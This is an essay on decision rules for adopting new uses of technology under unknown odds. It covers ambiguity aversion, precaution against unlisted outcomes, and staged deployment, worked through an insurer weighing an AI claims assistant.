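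That shows that people with training in probability charge for ambiguity, but not that they do so out of distaste, because an insurer can have an ordinary financial reason. Suppose an insurer covers 100 operators that all adopt the same new use, and it expects an average of 100 harmful errors a year. If the shared rate is 90% likely to be 0.5 per 100,000 and 10% likely to be 5.5, the insurer will face about 50 errors or about 550, and it must hold enough capital to pay $550 million. If the rate were known to be 1 per 100,000, it would rarely face more than 130. A Bayesian insurer would also charge extra for the unknown rate, because selling more policies does not average out a mistake about a rate they all share.

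If there were 100 unrelated new uses, each with its own unknown rate, the high and low rates would largely cancel, and the total would usually fall between about 65 and 135. The motive for a large extra charge would be easier to see in that portfolio, because the charge would be hard to explain without some dislike of unknown odds. For AI systems, a shared rate is probably more common, because many customers use the same model and a fault in it affects all of them.

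### Reversed plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that Ellsberg's choices look sensible only because each is made once, with no opportunity to learn. Their test is whether a person would be embarrassed by her choices once someone explained their consequences.

Suppose a woman who follows maxmin can bet on "black or yellow" in the three-colour urn. After the draw, but before she sees the ball, someone will tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she wins; otherwise, she may stay with black or switch to red. At the start she plans to stay with black, because that plan wins with a probability of exactly 2/3. But once she hears that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. Maxmin then requires her to switch, which leaves her with "red or yellow", the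 bet she had turned down.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that this can cost her money whatever the colour of the ball. If she pays a small fee for the chance to carry out her plan and then abandons the plan, she is left with "red or yellow" minus the fee, though she could have had that bet for free. If she foresees the reversal, she will prefer not to hear about the yellow ball and may even pay to stay ignorant, which is odd for someone who dislikes a lack of information.

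Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that walking blindly into the losing plan is irrational, but denies that refusing the information is. In his account, information keeps its value under ambiguity, but here receiving it also leaves the woman free to choose something other than black, a freedom she would rather not have. If she could commit to black in advance, she would have no reason to avoid the news. Her refusal therefore reflects a trade-off between the value of information and the value of commitment, rather than a fear of information.

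He also argues that some awkwardness is unavoidable. A theorist may want to allow any attitude to ambiguity, have people stick to their plans, and have them ignore whatever can no longer happen. The sure-thing principle makes the last two compatible, so a theorist who gives it up must restrict one of the three. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, for example, keep people to their plans by letting the plan affect how they update their beliefs. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that two people could then draw different conclusions from the same news because of options they no longer have.

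They had also considered the appeal to commitment. A smoker who flushes away her cigarettes is guarding against a craving she cannot reason away, but a person chooses how she handles uncertainty and can change her approach if it makes her hide from evidence. Siniscalchi accepts the embarrassment test but uses it to defend the preference for known odds. He argues that if someone has thought all this through and still prefers known odds, a theorist who calls her irrational is only reporting his own taste.

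I think neither side can settle this with the test they both accept, because people who reflect on the urns do not all reach the same conclusion.

Some of Ellsberg's respondents gave up their choices, others kept them, and one, Howard Raiffa, felt guilty and went back to his analysis.

The objection is also limited. Al-Najjar and Weinstein say they do not address minimax regret. The woman's reversal depends on yellow making up for a shortage of black, so that news about yellow removes her hedge. The operator has a single unknown rate and no such hedge to lose.

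The operator has trouble learning, however. If it follows maxmin, treats every rate in the range as a fixed possibility and updates each one separately, a million cases without a harmful error would leave the range unchanged. This is because, if the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a harmful error in the next case is still 1 in 10,000, whatever the record. The operator needs a further rule for dropping rates that fit the record badly. If it drops any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time, it needs about 150,000 clean cases to bring the top of the range down to break-even. Collecting that many would take a year and a half at full volume, and an operator that refuses to deploy will not collect them in service.

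Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute the urn choices to a habit from ordinary life. A person who offers you a bet or a used car often knows more than you do, so it makes sense to be wary of unknown odds, and people stay wary even when nobody has rigged the urn. Similar caution can make sense for a new use of a technology. If a supplier proposes the use, chose the 2,000 trial cases and earns money when the operator says yes, the operator has reason to suspect that the odds are worse than they look. But the same would be true of an old use, and the remedy is for the operator to raise its risk estimate or run its own trial.

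### Who sets the range

These results depend heavily on the range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, which the operator chose. The trial is too small to set the upper limit, because even at a rate of 1 in 1,000 it would have about a 14% chance of showing no harmful errors. If the operator extends the range to that rate, the worst case becomes a loss of $98 million a year, and the share to deploy under minimax regret falls from 19% to about 2%. If the range stops at 3 in 100,000, the share rises to 66%. A manager who wants approval can pick a narrow range as easily as a favorable reference class, and an opponent can pick a wide one. Either range covers only the harms that someone thought to list.

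Dominitz and Manski consider it a weakness that the standard theory draws a sharp line between possible and impossible without explaining where the line should go. They propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Suppose the operator gives every rate in the original range a membership of 1, gives a rate of 1 in 1,000 a membership of 0.1, and multiplies each regret by its membership. The share to deploy is then about 16%, so the remote possibility changes the answer only a little. They find that this weighting works well with minimax regret but often breaks basic requirements of reasonable choice when combined with maximin, the version of maxmin that looks at the worst state. The decider must still use judgement to set the degrees of membership.

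The calculations so far have also given refusal a certain payoff of zero. Ellsberg saw that his rule would favour existing practice over innovation, perhaps even when existing practice was very risky, and he warned that confidence in the familiar can rest on ignoring "some treacherous possibilities". Suppose clerks now handle the cases, nobody has counted their harmful errors, and their rate of such errors could also be anywhere from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000. Suppose too that the $20 benefit per case is only the saving in staff time. The worst case for keeping the clerks is then a loss of $10 million a year, against $8 million for the assistant. Although the assistant is as new as before and its odds are no better known, the operator now deploys it under maxmin. Under minimax regret, if the two rates can vary independently, the operator sends about 60% of the cases to the assistant instead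 of 19%.

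## The view that new uses bring outcomes nobody listed

The rules for unknown odds all start from a range of rates for harms that somebody has thought of. Some people think harms that nobody listed, such as the clerks' slow loss of skill in the claims office, are a better reason to hold back from a new use than vague probabilities are.

Grant and Quiggin consider an organisation choosing between an option it understands well and one whose results depend heavily on possibilities it has not considered. They argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the less understood option look better than it is, and a rule favouring the familiar option can offset the error.

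Bordley notes that surprises that would affect all the options equally don't change which one to choose, so the argument works only if surprises would affect the options differently. The running example meets this condition. The familiar use has been through 1,000,000 cases and the new one through about 2,000, so surprises in the familiar use have had far more chances to appear. For the argument to work, the surprises must also be bad on balance, which is harder to show.

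### Caution without a probability

A person can't name a possibility she has never thought of, but she can believe that some exist. Grant and Quiggin treat this belief as ordinary induction. If a manager reviews earlier projects and keeps finding that her list missed something important, she has reason to expect a gap in her present list too. For a routine task, her experience may instead suggest that the list is complete for practical purposes. She can use this reasoning to decide which decisions to worry about, but not to get a probability for an expected-value calculation. She can only adopt a rule of thumb, which will look like a waste of money by the figures she has.

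Grant and Quiggin's model shows how such a rule can still be worthwhile. Suppose the new use will earn the expected $1 million if nothing unlisted goes wrong, but an unlisted hazard would cause a $20 million loss instead. A $100,000 study would reveal the hazard. A fully informed outsider puts the chance of the hazard at 10%, while the operator has never thought of it.

An operator that trusts its list expects the study to find nothing, so it skips the study and deploys. Its true expected result is 0.9 × $1 million − 0.1 × $20 million, a loss of $1.1 million. Under what Grant and Quiggin call the strong form of the precautionary principle, an operator with a secure alternative rejects every plan that is open to unfavourable surprises, so it doesn't deploy and ends up with zero. The strong form rules out even the study, because finding a hazard would leave the operator $100,000 worse off than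 doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin find this "somewhat perverse" and propose a modified form, which permits a plan with a fallback that limits the loss. The operator then pays for the study, deploys only if the study finds no hazard, and can expect $800,000.

They prove that the modified form does better than the strong one whenever an unfavourable surprise is less likely than not, provided that the gain left after paying for the study exceeds the loss under the fallback. But the proof assumes that the study works. If the study in the example missed the hazard half the time, the expected result would fall from a gain of $800,000 to a loss of $200,000, and refusing would be better. Studies of new uses probably do miss things, because somebody has to decide where to look. For example, a two-week trial would not show clerks losing a skill over several years.

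The case for caution is stronger when the person proposing a use does not bear its harms. In a second version of the model, a proponent collects the benefit, the public suffers the damage and a regulator decides whether to approve the project. If the regulator approves any project whose listed risks look acceptable, the proponent has no reason to pay for a study, since its findings could only give the regulator grounds to refuse. The proponent has to pay for the study or give up if the regulator instead refuses every unstudied project that may hold surprises. Grant and Quiggin conclude that the precautionary principle works here as a rule about the burden of proof, which acts as a novelty trigger and does not require anyone to set a premium.

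### A state with no label

Dominitz and Manski try to include the missing outcomes in the calculation. They assign a degree of membership to the labelled states, which are the possibilities on the list, and to a single residual state that covers everything else. In standard theory, the residual state has a membership of 0, but they allow it to be higher.

Membership differs from probability in two ways. Memberships need not add up to one, so an operator can raise the residual state's membership from 0 to 0.05 and leave every labelled state at 1, which avoids the difficulty that Shackle noticed. Membership also concerns which states belong on the list, whereas a probability in the standard theory measures how likely a state is if the truth is somewhere on the list.

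Dominitz and Manski illustrate the problem with a study of the US Federal Reserve by the economists Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent. Cogley and Sargent treated the central bank as weighing three models of the economy from the end of 1959, and gave a starting probability of 0.01 to each of the two that economists had not yet developed. Dominitz and Manski would place both in the residual state, since no central banker in 1959 could have named them.

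Nobody can say exactly how an option would turn out in the residual state, because a state with known results would be an ordinary labelled one. Dominitz and Manski ask only for limits on the difference between two options. Call the amount by which deploying would do worse than refusing the shortfall, and suppose it lies somewhere between a figure "low" and a figure "high". Let m be the membership of the residual state. If there is one labelled state, with a membership of 1, and deploying has an advantage A in it, their conditions become:

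weighted welfare: refuse if m × low ≥ A, and deploy if m × high ≤ A

weighted minimax regret: refuse if m × high ≥ A and high ≥ −low

Under the first rule, the operator adds up the advantages and shortfalls across states, each multiplied by its membership. Under the second, it minimises its largest regret, again multiplied by membership. The first rule depends on the smallest possible shortfall for a refusal, and the second on the largest. The condition "high ≥ −low" matters only if "low" is negative, meaning that a surprise could favour deploying.

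In the running example, the labelled state is the one in which the adjusted estimate is right, and the advantage, A, is $1 million. If the operator gives the residual state a membership of 0.05, a shortfall of $20 million in that state cancels the advantage, because 0.05 × $20 million is $1 million. An operator that is sure the shortfall there would be at least $20 million can therefore refuse under either rule. Twenty-two harmful errors in a year would cause a loss of that size, after counting the $2 million benefit.

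The rules give different results when the operator is less sure of the shortfall. Suppose it could be anywhere from $5 million to $40 million. The weighted amount then ranges from $250,000 to $2 million, with A in between, so weighted welfare doesn't settle the choice. Weighted minimax regret uses the $40 million figure, so under that rule the operator should refuse.

In effect, the novelty premium is the membership of the residual state multiplied by the shortfall. For the familiar use, the operator might set the membership at 0.001, so the same $20 million shortfall would justify a premium of only $20,000. But the result depends heavily on the membership figure, which is hard to defend. With a membership of 0.01 in the new use, the shortfall would have to reach $100 million to cancel the advantage. Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it difficult to give the residual state any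 figure, and they plan to test whether real decision-makers can use the idea.

A further weakness of the weighted welfare rule is that its result depends on how the operator divides up the states. If the operator splits its one labelled state into a busy year and a quiet year, each with a membership of 1 and an advantage of $1 million, the advantages add up to $2 million. The shortfall needed for a refusal doubles to $40 million, although nothing about the use has changed. Minimax regret avoids this problem because it uses only the largest regret in any one state. The operator could also avoid it by making the memberships add up to one, but then they would behave like probabilities, and the residual state in the original example would have a probability of about 4.8%.

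### What a discovery should do to beliefs

Sooner or later someone notices an outcome that was missing from the list. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, work out how beliefs should then change. Suppose the operator gives a 6% chance to a costly wrong decision next year, 3% to a leaked file and 91% to neither, treating the three as exclusive. It then learns that clerks can lose the skill to check the assistant, and it gives this new outcome a 10% chance. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the probabilities of the old outcomes all fall by the same proportion, here a tenth, to 5.4%, 2.7% and 81.9%. A wrong decision is still twice as likely as a leak.

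In ordinary Bayesian updating, people rule out possibilities and spread the freed probability over the rest in proportion to their existing probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because people instead discover new possibilities and shift probability to them proportionally from the old ones. The result rests mainly on the assumption that discovering a new possibility should not change which of two options a person prefers if the options differ only in what they yield in the old possibilities.

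Karni and Vierø do not say why the new outcome should get 10% rather than 1%. They reply that standard Bayesian theory doesn't supply the starting probabilities either. More seriously for the present question, the person in their model treats her list of possible outcomes as complete until the discovery, so she has no reason for caution when she approves the new use.

Discoveries can also change the relative probabilities of outcomes a person already knew about. Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, imagines a patient who has disease A with a probability of 1/2, or B or C with a probability of 1/4 each. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, which he had never heard of, and that tests exclude one of them. If he thinks the variants are equally common, his probabilities become 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A is still twice as likely as B, but C, which was as likely as B, is now half as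 likely. The economist Valenzuela-Stookey similarly allows a new discovery to rule out something a person used to think possible. Piermont also shows that evidence unrelated to anything a person had foreseen can change her beliefs almost without restriction. If the operator found that its trial software had never recorded a whole class of errors, it would have little reason to keep treating wrong decisions as twice as likely as leaks.

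Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, add an outcome called "none of the above" and let a person attach a value to it before she knows what it is. The value can reflect fear or excitement. If the operator gives this outcome a 5% chance in the new use, it goes ahead as long as it values the unknown at more than −$19 million, since 0.95 × $1 million − 0.05 × $19 million is zero. Someone excited by the unknown could prefer a new medicine because it might do something nobody has described. The theory therefore allows precaution but doesn't justify it. It also leaves open whether finding one unlisted side effect reduces a person's sense of ignorance, because fewer may remain, or increases it, because there may be many more.

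The 5% itself could come from a count of past novelties. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies a rule from statistics that biologists also use to estimate how many species they have yet to find:

chance that the next case is of a new kind = (α × kinds seen so far + θ) / (cases so far + θ)

A larger θ means the person expects more novelty at the outset, and a larger α means past novelties lead her to expect more. In the oldest version, which the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, α is 0 and θ is 1. After the 2,000 trial cases, the chance that the next case is of a new kind is 1 in 2,001. Over the first 100,000 cases in service, the chance of meeting at least one new kind is 98%. For the familiar use, with its million cases, the same calculation gives 9%.

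So there is a principled reason to expect more surprises from the new use, though most of them might be trivial, such as a form in an unusual language. The rule does not predict whether a novelty will be harmful. It also applies only if the order of the cases carries no information, which would not be true if the work changes over time. And it would miss a harm like the clerks' loss of skill, which does not show up in any single case.

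### Keeping the principle for ruin

A narrower version of the view applies only to harm that can spread through a whole system and can never be undone, such as human extinction. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) take this position in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They would forbid any action that could cause such harm unless its proponents can show with near-certainty that it is safe. For local harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

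Their first argument is that small risks add up when repeated. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but someone who accepts it once has the same reason to accept it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance that ruin has occurred is 63%, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. Second, they treat harm that lasts forever as infinite. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinite expected harm, so no finite benefit can outweigh it.

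The repetition argument holds if the risk does not shrink quickly from one new use to the next. If each new risk were half the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never reach 2 in 10,000. The argument that ruin is infinitely bad has a more serious problem. If refusing also carries some chance of ruin, however small, both options have an infinite expected loss and the calculation cannot rank them. For example, a government that rejects a faster way to design vaccines might slightly raise the chance of a catastrophic pandemic. It could choose the option with the smaller chance of ruin, but then it would need the risk estimates that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

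Taleb and colleagues argue that an analyst can often tell whether harm could spread by looking at how a system is connected, even without knowing what the harm would be. For example, an assistant that serves one insurer can do only limited damage if the insurer can switch it off and correct its decisions. The operator can therefore defend an upper limit on the shortfall more easily than a probability for an outcome nobody has described.

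The ruin principle would not restrict most new uses. It does not cover the claims office, where the insurer can compensate customers, or surgical robots in mastectomy, where a patient could die but her death would not cause others. Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified organisms, which they think could cause global harm, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. They apply the principle to possible global harm whether or not its probability is known, so it would also cover a familiar activity that risked ruin.

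The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), applies the principle to a wider range of serious harms but requires precautions to be proportional. A precaution fails his test if the same standard of evidence and harm that supports it also counts against it. Among the precautions that pass, the less burdensome ones are preferred. This requirement could support restricting robotic mastectomy to clinical trials, since patients can have ordinary surgery in the meantime. If a robot offered the only treatment for an otherwise fatal cancer, a ban would fail the test because it would itself cause grave harm. In the claims office, if wrongly refused claims were serious enough to count, the requirement would support checking a sample of the assistant's decisions rather than banning it, provided the checks worked.

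### The surprises that come with refusing

The best-known objection to precaution comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He argued in 2003 that every course of action carries some risk, so a strong precautionary principle forbids regulating, not regulating and everything in between. Grant and Quiggin quote him as saying that "it leads in no direction at all". He added that people who think it does give direction are ignoring some of the risks.

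Grant and Quiggin accept part of this. They agree that the principle might reject every choice if no option is secure, so they apply it only when there is a secure option. A risky option can still count as secure if experience suggests that its risks are on the list. The clerks in the claims office may make many mistakes, but after decades of the same work, they are unlikely to make a new kind. A surprise counts as unfavourable only if it leaves the operator worse off than the secure option would, so fewer surprises count against the assistant when the clerks do worse work.

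Dominitz and Manski can answer Sunstein in another way, because their shortfall is a difference between two options. If refusing could also go wrong in ways nobody has listed, the operator has to lower the shortfall to allow for that. The safe option also isn't necessarily the one that changes least. They suggest that in climate policy it may be to cut emissions aggressively, because warming could turn out worse than every existing model predicts.

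These replies work when one option has a long record and conditions have stayed much the same, but not when every option is new. Doctors facing an unknown disease have no treatment they can rely on, and doing nothing is as unfamiliar as anything else they could try. An office whose experienced clerks have all retired has a milder version of the same problem. In such cases Sunstein's objection succeeds, and the decision-maker has to compare the options using whatever estimates she can make. The replies also do not address what has been lost in practice by refusing new uses.

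### Whether surprises are mostly bad

This view depends on surprises being bad on balance, and historically there have been both good and bad ones. Karni and Vierø mention that Columbus set out for India and found a continent he could not have listed, and that syphilis then became a new consequence of sex for Europeans. Their other examples of the unimaginable include HIV and the structure of DNA.

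For an operator that weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size, precaution against surprises is worthwhile only if the average surprise is a loss. This can fail even when most surprises are unpleasant. Suppose nine surprises in ten cost $1 million each and the tenth brings a gain of $20 million. The average surprise is then a gain of $1.1 million.

Pleasant surprises have an even larger effect on Dominitz and Manski's rules. Once the operator accepts that an unlisted outcome might favour the new use, the lower limit on the shortfall becomes negative, and weighted welfare can no longer reject a use that looks better in the labelled states, only approve it or give no answer. Under weighted minimax regret, the operator still refuses if the worst surprise would cost $40 million and the best would bring $10 million. If the best would bring $50 million, the operator deploys, because missing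 that gain would be its largest regret.

A record of past surprises in similar uses would be the most direct evidence that such surprises tend to be bad. Grant and Quiggin assume such a record in their model but do not provide one. The record would have to include good surprises too, but organisations are more likely to investigate an accident than an unexpected benefit. Someone who relied on incident reports would therefore conclude that nearly all surprises are bad.

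A better reason to expect unlisted outcomes to be harmful is the way people make the list. A supplier that wants approval will search harder for benefits than for harms, especially if others would bear the harms, so the outcomes it misses will tend to be harmful. This reason is weaker when an independent body draws up the list, and the missing outcomes could tend to be benefits if whoever wrote the list wanted the proposal to fail. Another reason applies to systems that people have adjusted over many years, such as a hospital ward. An unplanned change to something that already works well can make it worse in more ways than it can make it better. This reason gives less support to caution where the existing arrangement works badly.

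Even good evidence that surprises are harmful might not justify extra caution beyond the estimated risk, because an estimate adjusted for how past uses turned out already includes the surprises they brought. But such an estimate cannot include harm that takes longer to develop than those uses have been running, or harm too rare to have appeared among them.

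## The view that a new use should start small

So far the operator's choices have mostly been to run the new use at full volume or refuse it. People who favour staged deployment add a third, starting with a limited number of cases. They can accept the estimate of 1 harmful error in 100,000 cases and not mind unknown odds. They still treat the two uses differently because the operator hardly knows the new use's error rate and can learn a lot about it from a first stage, but would learn almost nothing about a rate it already knows well.

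### What a first stage is worth

Suppose the operator's beliefs about the new use follow the Gamma(0.1, 10,000) distribution from the earlier comparison. If it commits to 100,000 cases, its expected gain is $1 million. Suppose it instead handles 10,000 cases first and continues only if none ended in a harmful error.

A gamma distribution is easy to update: add the errors to the first parameter and the cases to the second. The chance of a first stage without harm is

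(10,000 / 20,000)^0.1 ≈ 0.933

The operator's beliefs then become Gamma(0.1, 20,000), with a mean of 1 in 200,000. Each remaining case has an expected gain of $15, so the other 90,000 are worth $1.35 million. If the stage produces one harmful error, the beliefs become Gamma(1.1, 20,000), with a mean of 5.5 in 100,000. That is nearly three times the break-even rate, so the operator stops. The first stage itself has an expected gain of $100,000, and the whole plan is worth

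$100,000 + 0.933 × $1.35 million ≈ $1.36 million

The additional $360,000 comes entirely from the 6.7% chance that the operator stops. In that case, the average rate is about 8 in 100,000, allowing for the possibility of several errors, and stopping avoids an expected loss of $5.4 million.

In the familiar use, the same stage is worth almost nothing. One harmful error would raise the estimate only from 1 to 1.09 per 100,000. Pushing the estimate past break-even would take 11 errors in 10,000 cases, and the operator expects 0.1. If the operator also stopped at any error in this use, its expected gain would fall to about $920,000, because 9% of the time it would abandon a good use over an error consistent with its original estimate.

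| Cases in the first stage of the new use | Chance of no harmful error | Estimate afterwards, per 100,000 | Expected gain of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full volume at once) | – | 1.0 | $1.00 million |
| 2,000 | 98% | 0.83 | $1.14 million |
| 10,000 | 93% | 0.50 | $1.36 million |
| 18,000 | 90% | 0.36 | $1.40 million |
| 30,000 | 87% | 0.25 | $1.37 million |

The best size is about 18,000 cases. This is close to the 19% share calculated earlier using minimax regret, but only by coincidence, because that calculation did not include learning.

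Staging can also justify a use that the ordinary rule rejects. If beliefs about the rate follow a Gamma(0.22, 10,000) distribution, the mean rate is 2.2 in 100,000, and full deployment has an expected loss of $200,000. A first stage of 10,000 cases has an expected loss of $20,000, but the staged plan as a whole has an expected gain of about $675,000. A novelty premium would make this use harder to begin, even though in this case poor knowledge of the rate is the reason to begin it on a small scale.

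The gain from starting small depends entirely on being able to stop. An operator that noticed every harmful error immediately and could halt at once would do better to start at full volume and stop at the first error, a strategy worth about $1.49 million. Limiting the volume helps when reports of errors arrive more slowly than new cases. If complaints take two months to arrive, an operator at full volume will have handled nearly 17,000 cases before it hears of the first error.

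### Irreversible choices

The idea comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied irreversible development in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) present a two-period version in *Quasi-Option Value*, which is easiest to follow with made-up figures.

Suppose a developer can build in a valley now or later. Building now earns $10 million in the first period. In the second, there is a 0.6 probability that the buildings will be worth $60 million and a 0.4 probability that they will cost $40 million. The expected value of building now is 10 + 36 − 16 = $30 million. If the developer forgets that she may learn something before the second period, she values waiting at 36 − 16 = $20 million, so she builds now. But if she will know the outcome before the second period,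 she can wait and build only if it is good, which makes waiting worth 0.6 × 60 = $36 million.

The $16 million difference between the two valuations of waiting is the quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The planner should still build now if the first period would earn $20 million, because building now would then be worth $40 million. Arrow and Fisher, as quoted by Fisher and Hanemann, write that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

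Fisher and Hanemann describe quasi-option value as a correction to a faulty analysis. A planner who ignores later information could reach the right decision by taxing development by an amount equal to the quasi-option value. If her analysis already accounts for that information, she needs no tax, and quasi-option value is not a separate benefit to add.

The operator's quasi-option value is $360,000, the difference between what the two-stage plan is worth with and without the chance to stop. This correction applies to committing everything at once, not to the use itself. If the operator compares refusal, full deployment and the staged plan, and values each properly, the comparison already accounts for the spread of the estimate, and a premium would double-count it. If the operator never considers stages, a premium won't repair the omission. With a premium of $360,000, full deployment still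 passes, and with one of more than $1 million, the operator refuses. In both cases the operator misses the staged plan, which is better.

People who hold this view can agree with the Bayesians that equal risk estimates deserve equal weight in a single irrevocable choice, and still want a rule that new uses begin with a limited stage. The rule would be rough, because some new uses already have well-tested error rates, and a limited stage would be as pointless for them as for a familiar use.

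### When only use brings the answer

In the valley example, people learn more over time whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which development itself produces the information. For example, an oil company off California has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann say the case for some development is stronger if nobody can learn without it. They consider dependent learning uncommon in environmental decisions, since a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

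An operator can learn some effects of a new use, but not all of them, from tests that don't affect customers. It can test the assistant on old claims, but those tests won't show how clerks will behave once they have the assistant.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a model in which the case for starting small depends on whether the technology can be withdrawn. In the model, wider adoption makes any harm more likely to show. Suppose each unit of adoption brings $1 of benefit in each of two periods, and also $3 of damage per period if the technology is harmful. A planner thinks harm is 35% likely and counts the second period 90% as much as the first. Over one period alone, the expected damage of $1.05 per unit exceeds the benefit. Yet if the planner can withdraw the technology, her best plan is to adopt it fully at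 once, because that reveals any harm soonest and she can then act on it. If she can't withdraw it, her best plan is to start at about 46% of full adoption and expand if no harm appears.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reach a more cautious result in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, where society learns about the risks as time passes. In their model, the best approach is to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up over time. Gans attributes the disagreement mainly to their assumption that people can learn about harm without adopting the technology.

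Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm chooses how fast to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more from success, or suffer less from harm, than society does. The regulator works out the path it would follow itself and caps the firm at that path, moving the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guarantee against the worst combination of what the firm might know and what it might want. The regulator also never has reason to go back on the cap. For the claims office, this would mean a monthly limit on cases that is set by someone other than the supplier and rises after good results.

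### How much a clean record proves

A clean first stage is good news, but it is weak evidence that the use is safe. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n cases without a harmful error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that would still produce so clean a record 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this formula to Hanley and recommend it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a record with no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the system meets the bound, which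 depends on what people believed beforehand.

After 10,000 clean cases, the upper bound on the rate of harmful errors is 30 per 100,000. That is fifteen times the break-even rate, which is why the maxmin operator needed 150,000 clean cases. A use with a true rate of 5 per 100,000, which would lose $3 million a year, has a 61% chance of completing the first stage without a harmful error. Under the operator's own beliefs, a clean stage lowers the chance that the rate is above break-even only from 12% to 7%. The stage was still worth $360,000 because it often detects very high rates, which account for most of the expected loss.

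Using the upper bound as the estimate in the decision rule would be a mistake. At 30 per 100,000, the new use would appear to lose $28 million a year, and the operator would refuse it even after a perfect trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious bounds can backfire in decision calculations, and recommends using the full range of beliefs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism, as happened with the EPA's cautious values. An operator that judged new uses by their upper bounds and familiar ones by their averages would be applying a very large novelty premium without having decided to.

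### Confidence bootstrapping

American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. Nobody can drive that far before the first sale. The paper proposes that the developer instead make a safety claim about only the next stretch of driving, and renew it as the car's record grows.

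Strigini (2025) explains the intuition with a hypothetical airliner. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most 1 flight in 10 million, but 10% turn out much worse, at 1 in 100. A passenger on an early flight then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong. Safe flights make that possibility less likely, so the risk falls to about 1 in 18,000 after 300 of them and about 1 in 7 million after 1,000.

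Bishop and his colleagues avoid having to say how bad the bad models are. They start with a probability, say 90%, that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the driving done so far, and let r be the length of the next stretch as a multiple of the past one. The chance that the next stretch is also free of mishaps is

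(0.9 + 0.1 × x^(1 + r)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x)

Nobody knows x, so the calculation uses the value that gives the lowest chance that the next stretch is safe. That value is in the middle of the range, because a faulty system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails very rarely will probably get through the next stretch too. If the next stretch is five times as long as the past one, the lowest chance is 94%, at an x of about 0.69. If the two stretches are equally long, it is about 97%.

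The developer can use this to plan the size of its fleet. With a constant number of cars, two months without a mishap support roughly 95% confidence about the next ten. A growing fleet does the same amount of driving in less time, so the confidence covers a shorter period. If cars join at a steady rate, a year of safe driving covers about another year and a half instead of five years. In one example, a developer runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period of confidence to 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

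The method depends heavily on the initial confidence. For a stretch a hundred times longer than the record, the developer can claim 95% confidence only if it was already about 95% sure that the system had no faults. Bishop and colleagues also assume that neither the system nor its use changes, and that early trips resemble later ones, so a summer of driving doesn't support a claim about winter. When the setting does change, the developer needs further assumptions about how much of the old record still applies, as in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026). A single mishap eliminates the confidence entirely. That is reasonable for a mine vehicle, which should never have a mishap, but not for the claims assistant, which is worth using even if it makes one harmful error a year. The gamma calculation suits the assistant better because an error only raises the estimate.

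Aviation can be read as an older case of the same practice. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that flight tests before certification may amount to about a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 family had flown more than 62 million. The tests can't support confidence in an aircraft type's whole service life, but they might support it for the few aircraft that fly in the first six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger.

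### When a pilot is not worthwhile

The staged plan in the running example had no cost of its own, but real staged plans usually do. If the operator has to wait for the first stage's results before continuing, each month of delay loses about 8,300 cases. A delay of a little over three months would cancel the $360,000 advantage if the use lasted only a year, but it would matter much less if the use lasted ten years.

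*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), written by an employee of an investment firm that specialises in AI, compares three actions: deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. The company choosing among them doesn't know how good AI will be next year. Deploying now earns income immediately but ties the company to a system that may capture only part of next year's improvement. Waiting keeps the choice open. A pilot also keeps the choice open and makes the company better at using AI, but it costs money and brings in none.

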